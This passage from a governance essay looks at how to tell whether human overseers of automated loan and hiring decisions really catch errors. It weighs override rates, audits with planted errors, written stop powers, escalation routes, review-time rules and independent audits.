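A low override rate may mean that the software is good or that the reviewer is passive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing at all. That is a fair conclusion if the operator has handled thousands of files, but not if they have handled only a few dozen, which may contain no mistakes to correct.

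A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed the AI's advice in only 55% of cases, yet they failed to prevent discrimination. Each choice was between two applicants, so someone who ignored the advice completely could have matched it about half the time by chance.

Even an override rate that matches the AI's error rate is weak evidence that the overseer is catching the errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan refusals are wrong, and a loan officer overturns 50 at random. The officer will correct only two or three of the mistakes and approve about 47 people the bank was right to refuse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases. Most reviews look at the decisions an overseer changed, but a passive overseer's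 mistakes are among the decisions left unchanged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that overseers give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements.

Planted errors, like the deliberately wrong scores suggested earlier for EU loan officers, are the clearest test of whether the overseer recognises errors. They must look realistic, and they should include faults nobody has warned the overseer about, such as the software counting an applicant as unemployed when the applicant has submitted payslips. The auditor still needs the rehearsed stop to test whether anyone can act on the errors.

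### Repairs, their costs and the objections

The cheapest fix is to put the power to stop the software in writing. The document should specify who may halt the software, who deputises at night or on holiday, what evidence is enough, and who may restart it. At the EU bank, it could let any two loan officers suspend the software for a day if they find the same unexplained error in five files. A lawyer could draft this in a few hours, and most of the expense comes from halting software that was working. The bank handles about 475 applications each working day, so a mistaken two-day halt would delay about 950 people unless the bank had a fallback.

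The strongest objection is that people may not use a power they have. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man was caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes while riders passed him. None of them pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Unlike a loan officer, the riders did not have to worry about upsetting a boss. Regular rehearsals should help, as should a written promise not to penalize anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith.

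That promise matters even more when an employee goes over a manager's head. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors privacy in the EU's own institutions, advises that operators should be able to act "without fear of repercussions". A protected route to the board, or to the head of a government agency, would let the loan officer report the parental leave problem even if a team leader dismissed it. The main drawback is that senior people would spend time on some reports that turn out to be grievances or misunderstandings. A more serious problem is that a warning can reach the top and change nothing. Australian officials had legal advice against Robodebt before it began. The board or agency head should therefore have to reply in writing within, say, five working days, which would also give auditors a record to check.

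A minimum review time of five minutes would require each of the three lenders to hire about one more employee, since reviewing 2,000 refusals a month would take 167 hours. The online lender in the earlier sampling calculation, which refuses 4,000 people a day, would need about 45 reviewers. Rastogi and colleagues found that more time helps people move away from a wrong recommendation, but a bored officer will wait out the five minutes and then click "approve". It would be better to limit the number of files per day and require officers to record their own view before they see the score.

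A public register would list the owner of each system and could show what that person is allowed to do about it. Publishing it costs little, but someone has to update it whenever people change jobs. Journalists have had trouble finding out who the American CAIOs are, which suggests that updates are easy to neglect. A register would help a refused parent or an employee in another department find the right person quickly. But it could make matters worse by giving the public someone to blame without giving that person any more power. To reduce this risk, lenders could publish the names of senior owners and only the job titles of junior ones, and state beside each entry whether the owner can halt the system.

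Independent audit is the most expensive repair and the only one that would show whether the others work. Langer and colleagues compare checklist audits with empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist confirms that training took place and that a stop button exists, which is quick but may miss an overseer who learned nothing. In an empirical test, the auditor watches overseers at work and counts the errors they catch. This requires people who know how to run experiments, and the organisation may have to repeat the test after each update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise of starting with the checklist and testing where the answers are unclear. A lender could also go straight to testing for systems that can do serious harm, such as loan scoring.

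The best argument against audits is that nobody has agreed on what counts as passing, so a lender can defend almost any result afterward. The lender and the auditor could partly solve this by writing down the pass mark before the test. If an overseer had to catch at least 15 of 20 planted errors, one who normally catches 85% would pass about 93% of the time, and one who normally catches 60% would pass only about 13%. The lender would have to defend its choice of 15 to the regulator, but it could no longer lower the mark after seeing the score.
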